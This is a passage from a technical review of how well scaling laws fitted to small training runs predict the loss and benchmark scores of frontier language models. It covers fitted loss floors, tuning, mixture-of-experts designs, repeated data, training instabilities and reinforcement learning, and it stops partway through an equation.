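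The 39% figure also depends on how the study defined predictability. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores followed a simple curve that becomes a straight line when the loss is transformed. Some of the sudden improvements would fit an S-shaped curve, although nobody could have predicted where the rise would begin from the flat part alone. The researchers describe their result as a finding about current practice, which better methods may improve.

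The studies also disagree on a more factual question, whether to predict accuracy in one step or two. Bhagia and colleagues had also tried a single equation, and its average error was above 30 points. But their equation had seven constants and was fitted to 16 finished models, while Apple's has two constants and was fitted to far more runs. Apple could use such a simple equation because it held the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. Its success in extrapolating by a factor of 6.7 is also weak evidence that it would work for factors of 200 or 3,800. Predicting accuracy in one step may well be better where developers have many runs with the same recipe, but the evidence favours two steps for overtrained models and a small number of runs.

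For anyone worried about new and possibly dangerous abilities, the low success rate in the broad collection of tasks seems more relevant than Apple's results. Apple's method, like OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming ability, leaves out anything small models can't do at all. The answer loss might still give some warning, provided someone has written a test for the ability and small models improve steadily on it.

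*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful on one point than Lourie's earlier, pessimistic study. It still describes scaling laws for tasks as having mixed results, but it relies on a finding from previous work that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when their sizes, settings and architectures differ. If this holds generally, a developer can use loss to tell which of two designs is better, even if it can't predict what the better one will be able to do.

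### Predictions from existing models

Training a ladder of models is expensive, but hundreds of models are already public. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used public models instead of training new ones. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at several sizes.

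The scores move together. Three underlying numbers per model explain about 97% of the variation across the benchmarks, and the most important one, a sort of general ability, explains nearly 80% on its own. If S stands for the three numbers and C for training compute, then within a family f

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

where θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently that family turns compute into ability. The score Y on some more complex task then follows an S-shaped curve that is the same for every family:

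log(Y/(1 − Y)) ≈ w·S + c

The weights w and the constant c depend on the task. This lets researchers fit one curve to models from many developers, even when some need far more compute than others to reach the same level.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. The curves did well on four tasks that others had called "emergent", meaning that the ability seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale. With enough models, the sudden jumps turned out to be steep but smooth increases. The curves also predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, although each of these tests had only one or two held-out models.

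Their strongest evidence is a pre-registered forecast. They published their fitted equations in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the four "emergent" tasks held up. Few of the other studies of task performance published their equations before the test models came out.

But these forecasts start from a model's benchmark scores, not its compute. When Ruan and colleagues used compute alone across families, the predictions were much worse. Someone therefore has to train Llama 3.1 405B and test it on ordinary benchmarks before the method can predict its performance on harder tasks. To make a forecast before training, a developer would need enough smaller models from the same family to estimate θ_f and ν_f, and would have to assume the larger model will be equally efficient. The method mainly supports the claim that abilities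 rise together, which is weaker than the claim that compute predicts them.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score attainable with a given amount of compute. They combined about 5,000 existing evaluations of public models with more than 2,000 new ones. Most of these models had undergone further training after pretraining, which can add abilities. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores, so only 2% of models at each level of compute should score above it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the attainable scores were 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on a harder version of MMLU, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions.

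They then checked whether curves fitted to older models held for newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. This test alone is lenient, because even a curve that is far too high can miss by at most 2 points, but a measure that also penalises such curves was stable too. The average miss across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The comparison covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so it shows that a curve can stay valid for some months but not that it can be extended to larger models.

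Mathematics was the main exception. The boundary kept rising, so curves fitted to older models soon underestimated newer ones. In a separate fit that includes release dates, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On the harder MMLU it rose from 15% to 52%. *Olmo 3* reports a smaller gain even before the later training stages, with the 7-billion-parameter base model's MATH score rising from 19.1% in the OLMo 2 generation to 40.0% in Olmo 3. Compute alone is therefore a poor predictor of an ability while developers are still improving how they train models for it.

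### Model families and leaked test questions

Each method makes assumptions about which models are comparable. The ladder and the Apple equation apply to a single recipe, so a change in data or design requires new small runs. Ruan and colleagues allow efficiency to differ between families but assume it is constant within each one. That assumption fails if a developer improves its data between the small models and the large one. Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on text written by other models, were an outlier in the study, with unusually high ability for their compute. Zhang and colleagues ignore families and treat all models with the same compute as one population, so an unusually efficient new family would appear above the boundary, as happened in mathematics. Many of their thousands of models are also variants of the same base models, which makes the effective sample much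 smaller than the number of models.

Another problem with public models is contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in the training data and models score well by remembering the answers. Ruan and colleagues say their method doesn't account for it. If the leaked questions came from the standard benchmarks, the method would overestimate a model's general ability and therefore its performance on harder tasks.

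Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing two mathematics tests. AIME 2025, a competition for American school students, took place in February 2025, so only models released later could have trained on its questions. They checked whether those models did better on it than their scores on MATH-500, an older test, would suggest. The later models did slightly better, but with 90 models the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and modest contamination remains possible. Leaks that raise both scores together would also not show up in this comparison. Anyone can check fully open models such as OLMo more directly, by searching their training data for the test questions.

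## How far a curve fitted to small runs can be extended

The open forecasts of loss and test scores extended to at most a few hundred times the compute of the runs they were based on, far short of the frontier. Marin's Delphi forecast extrapolated from 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to 10²³, a factor of about 300. Forecasting a run of 10²⁶ FLOP from the same small runs would require extrapolating by a factor of about 300,000.

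Even if the same equation holds at every scale, researchers have to estimate its constants from small runs, and small errors in those estimates lead to larger errors in the predictions the further they extend the curve.

### Errors in the exponent

With compute split in the best way between model size and data, the Chinchilla equation reduces to

L(C) = E + A/C^b

where E is the irreducible loss, or floor, and A/C^b is the reducible loss. Suppose two curves agree at the largest fitted budget but their exponents differ by δ. At r times that budget, their reducible losses differ by a factor of

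r^δ = e^(δ ln r)

An error of 0.002 in the exponent changes the predicted reducible loss by about 1.1% when the curve is extended by a factor of 300, and by 2.5% at a factor of 300,000. The error grows only with the logarithm of the factor, so extending the curve 1,000 times further slightly more than doubles the error.

This error is small. The corrected Chinchilla constants give b = 0.178 and a reducible loss of 0.063 at 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2.5% error in the reducible loss is less than 0.1% of the total loss.

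Errors in the measured losses are a bigger problem, because the extrapolation magnifies them. In an appendix to *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues use a standard result for straight-line fits, which applies to the logarithm of the reducible loss if the floor is known. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements. With four equally spaced scales, numbered 1 to 4, the weight of measurement j in a prediction at position s is

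h = 1/4 + (j − 2.5)(s − 2.5)/5

If the four budgets run from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a 1% error in the reducible loss at the largest budget causes a 1.8% error in the prediction at 10²³ FLOP and a 3.2% error at 10²⁶. If the reducible loss at the smallest budget is 1% too high, the fitted line is too steep, and the predictions at 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP are 1.3% and 2.7% too low.

### Why the irreducible loss matters more

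These calculations treat the floor as known, but researchers usually have to estimate it from the same runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives a simulated example in which a forecast's error band widens with distance from the fitted runs, even when the floor is fixed. Estimating the floor adds uncertainty, because changes in A and b can offset a change in the floor.

The table shows how far two curves can separate. The first uses the corrected Chinchilla constants:

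L = 1.817 + 0.917 × (C/(3 × 10¹⁹))^(−0.178)

The second has a lower floor, with the other two constants adjusted to match the first curve as closely as possible over Delphi's fitted range:

L = 1.700 + 1.038 × (C/(3 × 10¹⁹))^(−0.158)

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss with floor 1.817 | Loss with floor 1.700 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.199 | 3.193 | −0.2% |
| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.734 | 2.738 | +0.1% |
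| 3 × 10²⁰ | 2.426 | 2.421 | −0.2% |
| 10²³ | 2.033 | 1.988 | −2.2% |
| 10²⁶ | 1.880 | 1.797 | −4.4% |

Over the fitted range, the curves differ by less than the variation between repeated runs of a small model, which Cerebras measured at about 0.35%, so a handful of runs is too few to distinguish them. Several dozen would probably be enough if the variation were random, but adding runs would not remove a tuning error that changes steadily with model size.

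At 10²⁶ FLOP the gap is about 50 times the one caused by an exponent error of 0.002. The second curve's prediction is below the first curve's floor, so no amount of compute would reach that loss if the first curve is right. If the second is right, a developer could reach a loss of 1.880 with about a fiftieth of the compute.

A single larger run greatly reduces this uncertainty. If the two curves also have to agree to within 0.2% at 10²³ FLOP, their floors can differ by only about 0.016, and their predictions for 10²⁶ by about 0.5%. Delphi's largest run is therefore more useful for forecasting the frontier than many more small runs would have been. But even a 0.5% difference in loss at that scale corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 in compute, because little reducible loss is left.

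An accurate forecast does not always establish the value of the floor. In *Predict before you train*, the study of particle collisions, the forecasts were accurate, but the floor could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 with almost no change in how well the curve fitted. The best fit put it near zero, which cannot be right, since some of the collisions are impossible to classify with certainty. The curve could be extended by a factor of 110 because the floor still had little effect at that scale.

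The fitted floor also depends on the kind of model. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a floor of 2.80 for two-layer transformers with a 100-token context, about 1.0 higher than the corrected figure for DeepMind's runs. Differences in text and tokenizer may account for part of the gap, but such simple models presumably also miss patterns that deeper ones can learn. A better architecture could therefore go below a fitted floor.

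### Fits to Pythia and Chinchilla data

The simplest mistake is to leave out the loss floor, as OpenAI did in its 2020 equations. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted loss against model size for six Pythia models. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the mean squared error almost ten times as large.

In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (November 2026), Zhao and Ren tested how well such curves extrapolate. They fitted curves to the five smallest Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and used them to predict the three largest models' loss on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. For the 12-billion-parameter model, a power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low, which means it overestimated the typical probability of the right word by about 65%. Adding a floor reduced the average error on the three largest models from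 22% to 5.9%. For the Pythia models trained on text without near-duplicates, the error fell from 22% to 10%.

The extrapolation was short because every Pythia model trained on the same amount of text, so the largest model used less than nine times the compute of the largest one in the fit. The fixed amount of text also makes the curve's floor unusually important, because the floor includes the loss added by limited data. A curve without a floor did much better on Cerebras-GPT, where data grew with model size. LAMBADA loss also differs from ordinary loss, so an error of 22% is not typical of loss forecasts.

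Adding still more constants made the predictions for the larger models worse. When Zhao and Ren increased the number of constants from two to three and then five, the average error on the small models fell from 4.7% to 2.7% and then 2.1%. But the five-constant curve was off by 33% on the larger models. Five points can't determine five constants reliably, so the curve had fitted noise in the data. The condition number, which measures how strongly a fit can magnify small errors in the data, rose from 2 to 32 and then to almost 100,000.

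Zhao and Ren also used the 245 recovered Chinchilla runs. They fitted equations to the 221 runs with at most 4 billion parameters and tested them on the 24 larger ones. In two of the fits, they left out small runs with a loss above 3.15 as a rough way to remove runs that were too short. One of the larger runs also had a loss above 3.15, so the table gives the average error with and without that run.

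| Equation | Runs in the fit | Exponent for best model size | Error without the high-loss run | Error on all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power laws in size and data | 221 | 0.67 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Power laws in size and data | 205 | 0.56 | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Quadratic in the logarithms | 205 | 0.53 | 0.8% | 1.9% |

All three predict the loss to within about 2%, but they disagree about the best model size. A fit that included the larger runs found that the best model size grows with compute to the power 0.48. With 1,000 times the compute, the best model would then be 28 times as large, whereas an exponent of 0.67 would make it about 100 times as large. A good loss forecast from small runs is therefore weak evidence that the recommended model size is right.

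Leaving out high-loss runs improved the power laws' predictions on 23 of the larger runs but worsened them once the 24th was included, so the benefit depends on which runs a developer cares about. The quadratic did best on this short test but would be a poor choice for a long one, because a quadratic that flattens out eventually turns upwards and predicts that larger models perform worse.

The usual equation may also be too simple for these data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* compared it with two flexible statistical methods on the same Chinchilla runs, holding back a fifth of the runs each time for testing. The flexible methods had almost half the mean squared error, but they can only interpolate between existing runs and can't be trusted far beyond them. When the study fitted a separate curve of loss against data for each model size, the exponent mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6,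 whereas the Chinchilla equation assumes the same exponent for every size.

### Tuning small models

These curves are useful only if the small runs are well tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters on educational web text. They fitted the Chinchilla equation to models of up to 34 million parameters, used two larger sizes to make decisions during the research, and kept the largest size for the final test. Because they increased data in proportion to model size, the model in the final test used about 64 times as much compute as the largest model used to fit the curve.

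At each size they randomly varied seven training settings, including the learning rate, batch size and warm-up length. They tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest. Then they checked what they would have found with fewer combinations.

With 4 hyperparameter combinations per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the badly tuned runs still added too much noise for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. The full search gave a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character on the largest model.

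Large models need less tuning. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues explain this with the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which counts the independent directions in which a change of settings noticeably affects the loss. After M random trials, the gap between the best result found and the best possible one shrinks roughly as

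M^(−2/γ)

In their example, 100 trials with γ = 2 give the same accuracy as 14 trials with γ = 1 or 858 with γ = 3. They estimate that γ falls towards 1 as models grow. The formula ignores random variation between runs, so the true numbers would differ, but it shows why an ordinary search over a few learning rates can be enough for a large model and far too little for a small one.

If poor tuning leaves the smallest models further from their best possible loss than the larger ones, the fitted curve is too steep, and its forecast of a large run's loss is too low. Repeating the runs with more random seeds would not reveal the error, because every run would use the same poor settings.

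Poor tuning probably explains some of the failures of small studies. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* found scaling laws from small models unreliable, and a team that tries only a few settings could easily conclude that no law exists at that scale. Poor tuning also accounted for part of the gap between OpenAI's exponent and DeepMind's.

A group that starts from settings known to work would need fewer than 256 trials, since this search covered learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training also mattered. It cut the mean squared error on the test model by 98%, which makes the typical error about seven times smaller. Porian and colleagues found that this decay hardly changes the best split between model size and data, so it can matter much more for predicting loss than for choosing a model size. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters, and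 all of them gave reasonable laws.

Even thorough tuning did not make long extrapolations reliable. Lourie and colleagues compared independent fits, each using 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, mostly because their estimates of the floor varied widely.

Different assumptions about the floor can lead to opposite practical conclusions. The team compared transformers that normalize their internal signals before each block of computation with ones that do so after it. The first design was better at every size they studied. The second appeared to overtake it at some larger scale when they fitted a separate floor for each design, but not when they assumed a common floor. They prefer the first design partly because it is easier to tune, and advise against choosing whichever curve ends lowest.

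The largest test model used about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a 10²⁶ FLOP run would use about 7 million times as much. Small studies can therefore show that loss follows a regular curve and compare two designs near the sizes tested, but they can't show where the curve levels off.

### Which runs make a fit reliable

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected losses from 485 models that other people had already trained. The models came from more than 40 families, including Pythia, OPT, OLMo and Gopher. They fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, and in each family they predicted the largest model's loss from the losses of the smaller ones.

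The lowest error Choshen and colleagues typically reached was about 4%. Assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one, instead of fitting a curve, gave an average error of 18%. They consider 4% close to the practical limit, because earlier work had found differences of up to 3.5% between runs with different random seeds.

That limit seems too pessimistic for a purpose-built study. Cerebras and Marin both predicted their largest models far more accurately, and Cerebras found much less variation between seeds. Most of the families that Choshen and colleagues used were not designed for scaling laws, and their developers had not always tuned each size equally well. Someone who has to use whatever models are public can fairly expect an error of 4%.

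The number of models mattered as well as their size, and Choshen and colleagues suggest using at least five. Larger models generally gave better predictions, but a single unusual one could distort the fit, as Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model did. Leaving out one model at a time did not reveal which model was causing the problem. They therefore recommend training more models of different sizes instead of repeating the same size with several seeds.

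Including checkpoints saved during training, except those from the first 10 billion tokens, also improved the predictions. For OPT and Pythia, dropping those early checkpoints reduced the error from above 15% to between 4% and 10%. The small bias from unfinished checkpoints matters little when the target error is 4%, but it would be too large for a forecast meant to be accurate to 0.2%.

Lourie and colleagues avoided the problem by training each model at a constant learning rate and saving eight checkpoints. They then started a short extra run from each checkpoint, during which the learning rate fell almost to zero. Producing eight finished models this way takes about 2.1 times the compute of the main run, compared with about 5.6 times for eight separate runs.

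Borrowing constants from other model families takes even less compute but is riskier. Choshen and colleagues took the constants for model size from earlier work and predicted OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% from checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. The same method was off by 15% for OPT's 175-billion-parameter model when they extrapolated from 30 billion parameters, and by 37% when they extrapolated from 8.7 billion.

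How far a fit can be extended also depends on the ratio of data to model size in the small runs. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that when every run uses the same ratio, k, the fit is unreliable at other ratios. Since D = kN, the two penalties in the Chinchilla equation become A/N^α and (B/k^β)/N^β. Because α and β are nearly equal, both terms fall at almost the same rate as N grows, and fitting can't reliably separate their contributions to the loss. The fit may still predict larger runs at the same ratio.

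A group that cares about only one ratio may still do best with a simple curve. Videau and colleagues predicted the results of 112 high-compute runs from lower-compute runs made by another group. Near the best ratio, fitting a separate power law for each ratio gave an average error of 0.77%, compared with 0.88% for their own extended equation and 3.47% for the Chinchilla equation. But a curve fitted at one ratio can't show whether another ratio would be better.

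### Working with a fixed budget

Lourie and colleagues derive a rule for dividing compute between model sizes but have not yet tested it. Small models get many runs but little of the compute. In their example, where each size takes four times as much compute to train as the next smaller one, the largest size gets about three times the compute of the second largest but slightly fewer runs. The second-smallest size gets almost nothing, because its weight in the prediction is zero.

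That last recommendation assumes the floor is known. In the table above, the curve with the lower floor is higher in the middle of the fitted range and lower at both ends, so runs in the middle help tell the two curves apart. A group that has to estimate the floor should keep those runs.

A group with 10²¹ FLOP, for example, would have 1% of the compute of Delphi's largest run, or at least 700 hours on one modern graphics chip. It could use about 7% of this to try 256 combinations of settings at each of the four smallest model sizes in *Small-Scale Experiments*, and another 7% to try 16 combinations at each of the next two sizes, 67 million and 134 million parameters. Three test runs of 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each, with different seeds, would take about 15%. A final test of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 145 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the curve, would take half. The rest would cover learning-rate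 decay, failed runs and a few other ratios of data to model size. The group should publish its forecasts before it starts the test runs.

A study that extends a fitted curve should also be careful about the error it states. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) calculates 95% intervals from the uncertainty in the fitted constants, including how errors in one constant offset errors in another. This is better than giving a single number, but it assumes the equation is right. *Practical Scaling Laws* warns against the common method of refitting the curve to random resamples of the runs and reporting the spread of the predictions as the interval. That interval is too narrow because it measures only how much the curve moves and leaves out how far a new run is likely to be from it.

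*Practical Scaling Laws* instead recommends holding back the runs that used the most compute, predicting them from the smaller ones, and using the errors to set the interval. The held-back runs have to lie in the direction of the extrapolation, because errors on runs chosen at random are a poor guide to errors on larger ones. The number of held-back runs limits the confidence a group can claim. With seven, as in Delphi, an interval as wide as the largest error would be expected to contain a new result seven times out of eight, but only if the errors are independent and the new run is about as far beyond the fitted runs as the held-back ones were.

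A group has no measured errors for extrapolations longer than those it has tested. For these, it should report the extrapolation factor and the range of predictions from curves with different floors that fit its runs about equally well. With only the small runs in the two-curve example, the forecast loss at 10²⁶ FLOP should span at least 1.80 to 1.88, even though either curve by itself might have a stated error of a fraction of a percent.

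## Whether frontier training resembles the open experiments

A curve that fits small training runs perfectly can still give wrong predictions for a large run of a different kind. Most of the open scaling studies trained dense models, used mainly unrepeated text, and stopped after pretraining. The most capable models of 2026 also go through reinforcement learning, and most of the largest open-weight models of the past two years use a mixture-of-experts design.

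### The extrapolator's circle

Medical researchers have the same problem when they test substances on animals. *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research* (LaFollette and Shanks, 1995) argued that an animal test is a good guide to humans only if the two species don't differ in any way that affects the result. To be confident of that, researchers need detailed knowledge of the process in humans, and by then they probably know most of what the animal test could tell them. Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) named this problem the extrapolator's circle.

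A scaling law adjusts only for scale, so it can't account for other differences between the open experiments and frontier training. Toxicologists often adjust for differences between species with formulas based on body weight, which have the same limitation. LaFollette and Shanks objected that such formulas treat differences in kind as differences in degree. For example, humans, rats and pigs all get rid of the chemical phenol by attaching another molecule to it. Humans attach sulphate to 80% of it and rats to 45%, while pigs attach a different molecule to 95%.

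To know whether Delphi's curve applies to a closed model, an outsider would need to know how the developer trained the model and what loss it reached. An outsider who knew both would hardly need the curve.

According to Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Steel replied that researchers need to compare only the stages at which the two systems are likely to differ. A late stage is especially useful, because any important earlier difference should show up there. Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons from mould that cause cancer in rats but not in mice. Giving them to people in an experiment would be unethical, so researchers compared how the three species process the poison. Mice detoxified it very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells also looked more like rat cells in how the poison bound to their DNA. The researchers could therefore conclude, without tracing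 every step in humans, that the rat was the better model.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, pointed out that these researchers also had data on people who had already been exposed to aflatoxins and developed liver cancer. Predicting the effect of something new is harder. If nobody has handed out free mosquito nets in a region, past data can't show whether people there will hang them over their beds or use them for fishing. Forecasting how a model will perform before anyone has trained it is hard for a similar reason.

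Once a closed model exists, its developer controls the evidence about it. Anthropic gave the non-profit evaluator METR extensive access for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Khosrowi also distinguishes three levels at which two populations can differ: the values of the variables, the strength of their effects, and the structure of the process. In scaling research, a larger compute budget is a difference in values, a different exponent is a difference in strength, and an extra stage of training is a difference in structure. Extending a fitted curve accounts only for differences in values.

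The loss at the end of pretraining is useful to compare because it reflects the combined effect of the text, the architecture and the optimizer. An outsider who can measure a model's loss can check that combined effect without knowing the details of each. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it needs a separate comparison.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token to one or a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Adding experts increases the total parameter count but barely changes the compute per token, so the N in C ≈ 6ND becomes the number of active parameters, the ones the model uses for a given token.

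Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained 270 models with up to 5 billion parameters and between 1 and 32 experts. They fitted

L = aÊ^δ × N^(α + γ ln Ê) + bÊ^ω × D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

Here Ê is an adjusted count of the experts, c is the irreducible loss, and the other letters are fitted constants (the exponents on N and D are negative). For any fixed number of experts, this is the Chinchilla equation with different constants. The prediction was never off by more than 0.018 on the larger runs that the team left out of the fit.

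The table shows the best split between active parameters and tokens according to this equation.

| Compute (FLOP) | Experts | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1 (dense) | 1.7 billion | 9.7 billion | 5.7 |
| 10²⁰ | 4 | 1.2 billion | 13.9 billion | 12 |
| 10²⁰ | 16 | 0.81 billion | 20.7 billion | 26 |
| 10²¹ | 1 (dense) | 5.7 billion | 29.3 billion | 5.1 |
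| 10²¹ | 4 | 4.4 billion | 38 billion | 8.6 |
| 10²¹ | 16 | 3.3 billion | 51.2 billion | 16 |

Ludziejewski and colleagues concluded that a model with more experts should have fewer active parameters and train on more tokens. But the difference shrinks as compute grows. With 16 experts, the best dataset is 2.13 times the size of the dense model's at 10²⁰ FLOP and only 1.75 times at 10²¹. If the trend in their equation continues, the difference disappears at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Above that budget, the equation gives fewer tokens for models with more experts, so their conclusion may not hold at frontier scale even if the equation does.

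The ratios are also hard to transfer between studies. The best dense model in this study has only about 5 tokens per parameter, a quarter of the usual Chinchilla figure. Someone who combined this study's 16-expert ratio with the dense ratio from DeepMind's study would conclude that experts hardly change the best split.

Studies disagree even more about how much compute mixture-of-experts models save. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates of a factor of 2 regardless of scale, a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. In the last two studies, the saving grows with compute. Clark and colleagues (2022) had earlier found that mixture-of-experts models were more efficient only up to a certain size, but they kept the dataset fixed. When Ludziejewski and colleagues adjusted the dataset to each model, more experts always helped at a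 given compute budget.

Their models send each token to a single expert and have at most 32. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that every token uses. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, tested similarly sparse designs for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. It reported that reaching the same loss took 1.69 times less compute with 1 in 48 experts active than with 1 in 8, but only 1.15 times less than with 1 in 32. The benefit of extra sparsity therefore seems to level off, though outsiders can't refit Moonshot's curve because the company didn't release the runs behind it.

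### Repeated text

Large runs may use up the supply of good new text. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the best dataset size for a dense model at 10²⁶ FLOP is about 16 trillion tokens. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model finished its first pass through Nemotron-CC, the web collection that made up most of its training text, after about 5.4 trillion tokens. Nearly a third of Marin's mixture at that stage was already synthetic. An open group training at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to find more text, generate it, or train on the same text about three times.

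Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition in more than 400 runs, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens. They kept the form of the Chinchilla equation but replaced D with an effective number of tokens:

D′ = U × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Each repetition adds less than the one before. By this formula, four passes through a dataset are equivalent to one pass through about 3.7 times as much unique text, and 16 passes to one through about 10.6 times as much. The limit is about 16 times as much, however many passes are made. If the constant is the same in frontier training, three or four passes there should be nearly as useful as training on the same amount of new text.

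The constant depends on how developers train. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go if text was scarce and compute was not. With standard settings, extra passes over the data and extra parameters eventually made their models worse. The best weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, was about 30 times as strong as usual, and with it the loss kept falling as models grew. They estimated that this change, combined with averaging the predictions of several models, let them use about a fifth as much data as their baseline. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens, so that figure may not hold for trillions. But a frontier developer that has worked on this problem could get more from repeated text than Muennighoff's equation predicts.

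Scarcity also affects which text to train on. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering helps at small compute budgets but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A plausible reason is that filtering leaves less text, so a large run has to repeat it more often. A small experiment in which no dataset runs out would not show this effect.

### Instabilities in large runs

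Marin's 32-billion-parameter run had many more loss spikes than its 8-billion-parameter run, but at first it recovered quickly from each one. Marin limited the size of the weight updates and skipped the most unusual updates, which made the spikes milder but didn't stop them. After 80,000 steps and 2.7 trillion tokens, the spikes had become unavoidable. By then the run had used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, five times as much as the largest Delphi run.

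The team tried restarting with a rebuilt optimizer state, which helped for a few thousand steps, and then a different optimizer, which also failed. It finally changed the architecture by adding QK-Norm, which rescales the internal signals that attention compares so that the resulting scores can't grow without limit. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

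Size alone can't explain the instability. Marin's earlier 70-billion-parameter trial was stable without QK-Norm, and Meta seems to have trained the much larger Llama 3 405B without it. The Marin team thinks better-tuned settings might also have prevented the spikes. The parts of Marin's recipe worked together at 8 billion parameters but not at 32 billion. The book chapter *Causal Disanalogy I* describes a similar problem in animal research, where two species can have the same organs but the organs interact differently.

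Researchers can study some of these interactions in small models. In *Small-scale Proxies for Large-scale Transformer Training Instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) produced the same kind of runaway attention scores by raising the learning rate, and QK-Norm prevented that too. They could also predict some instabilities from how the scores grew with model size. This is close to Steel's method, since it compares the stage at which large models are likely to fail instead of the whole run. But researchers have to know which stage to watch, and in this case they knew it from earlier trouble with large models.

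Delphi uses the Qwen 3 architecture, which includes QK-Norm, so its small runs already include the fix from the 32-billion-parameter run. Its accurate forecast shows that loss is predictable with a training recipe that developers have already fixed at larger scale. The forecast is weaker evidence about a recipe that has never been used in a large run.

Long runs can also expose faults in the data that a short run might end too early to reveal. Near step 190,000, the training loss of Marin's model suddenly shifted while its loss on separate test text stayed the same. Marin traced the problem to its shuffling method, which could put related documents close together. A better shuffle removed the shift and lowered the test loss.

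### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. His post appeared the month after OpenAI published its own loss trend.

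*Anthropic の研究* (2026), by the Japanese news site oaoage, collects some of the figures that Anthropic used to illustrate the problem. The capability index in the table measures overall ability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140. A perfect forecast of pretraining loss would not have predicted these differences.

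The best open evidence on how these gains scale comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on experiments, mostly in mathematics, and fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

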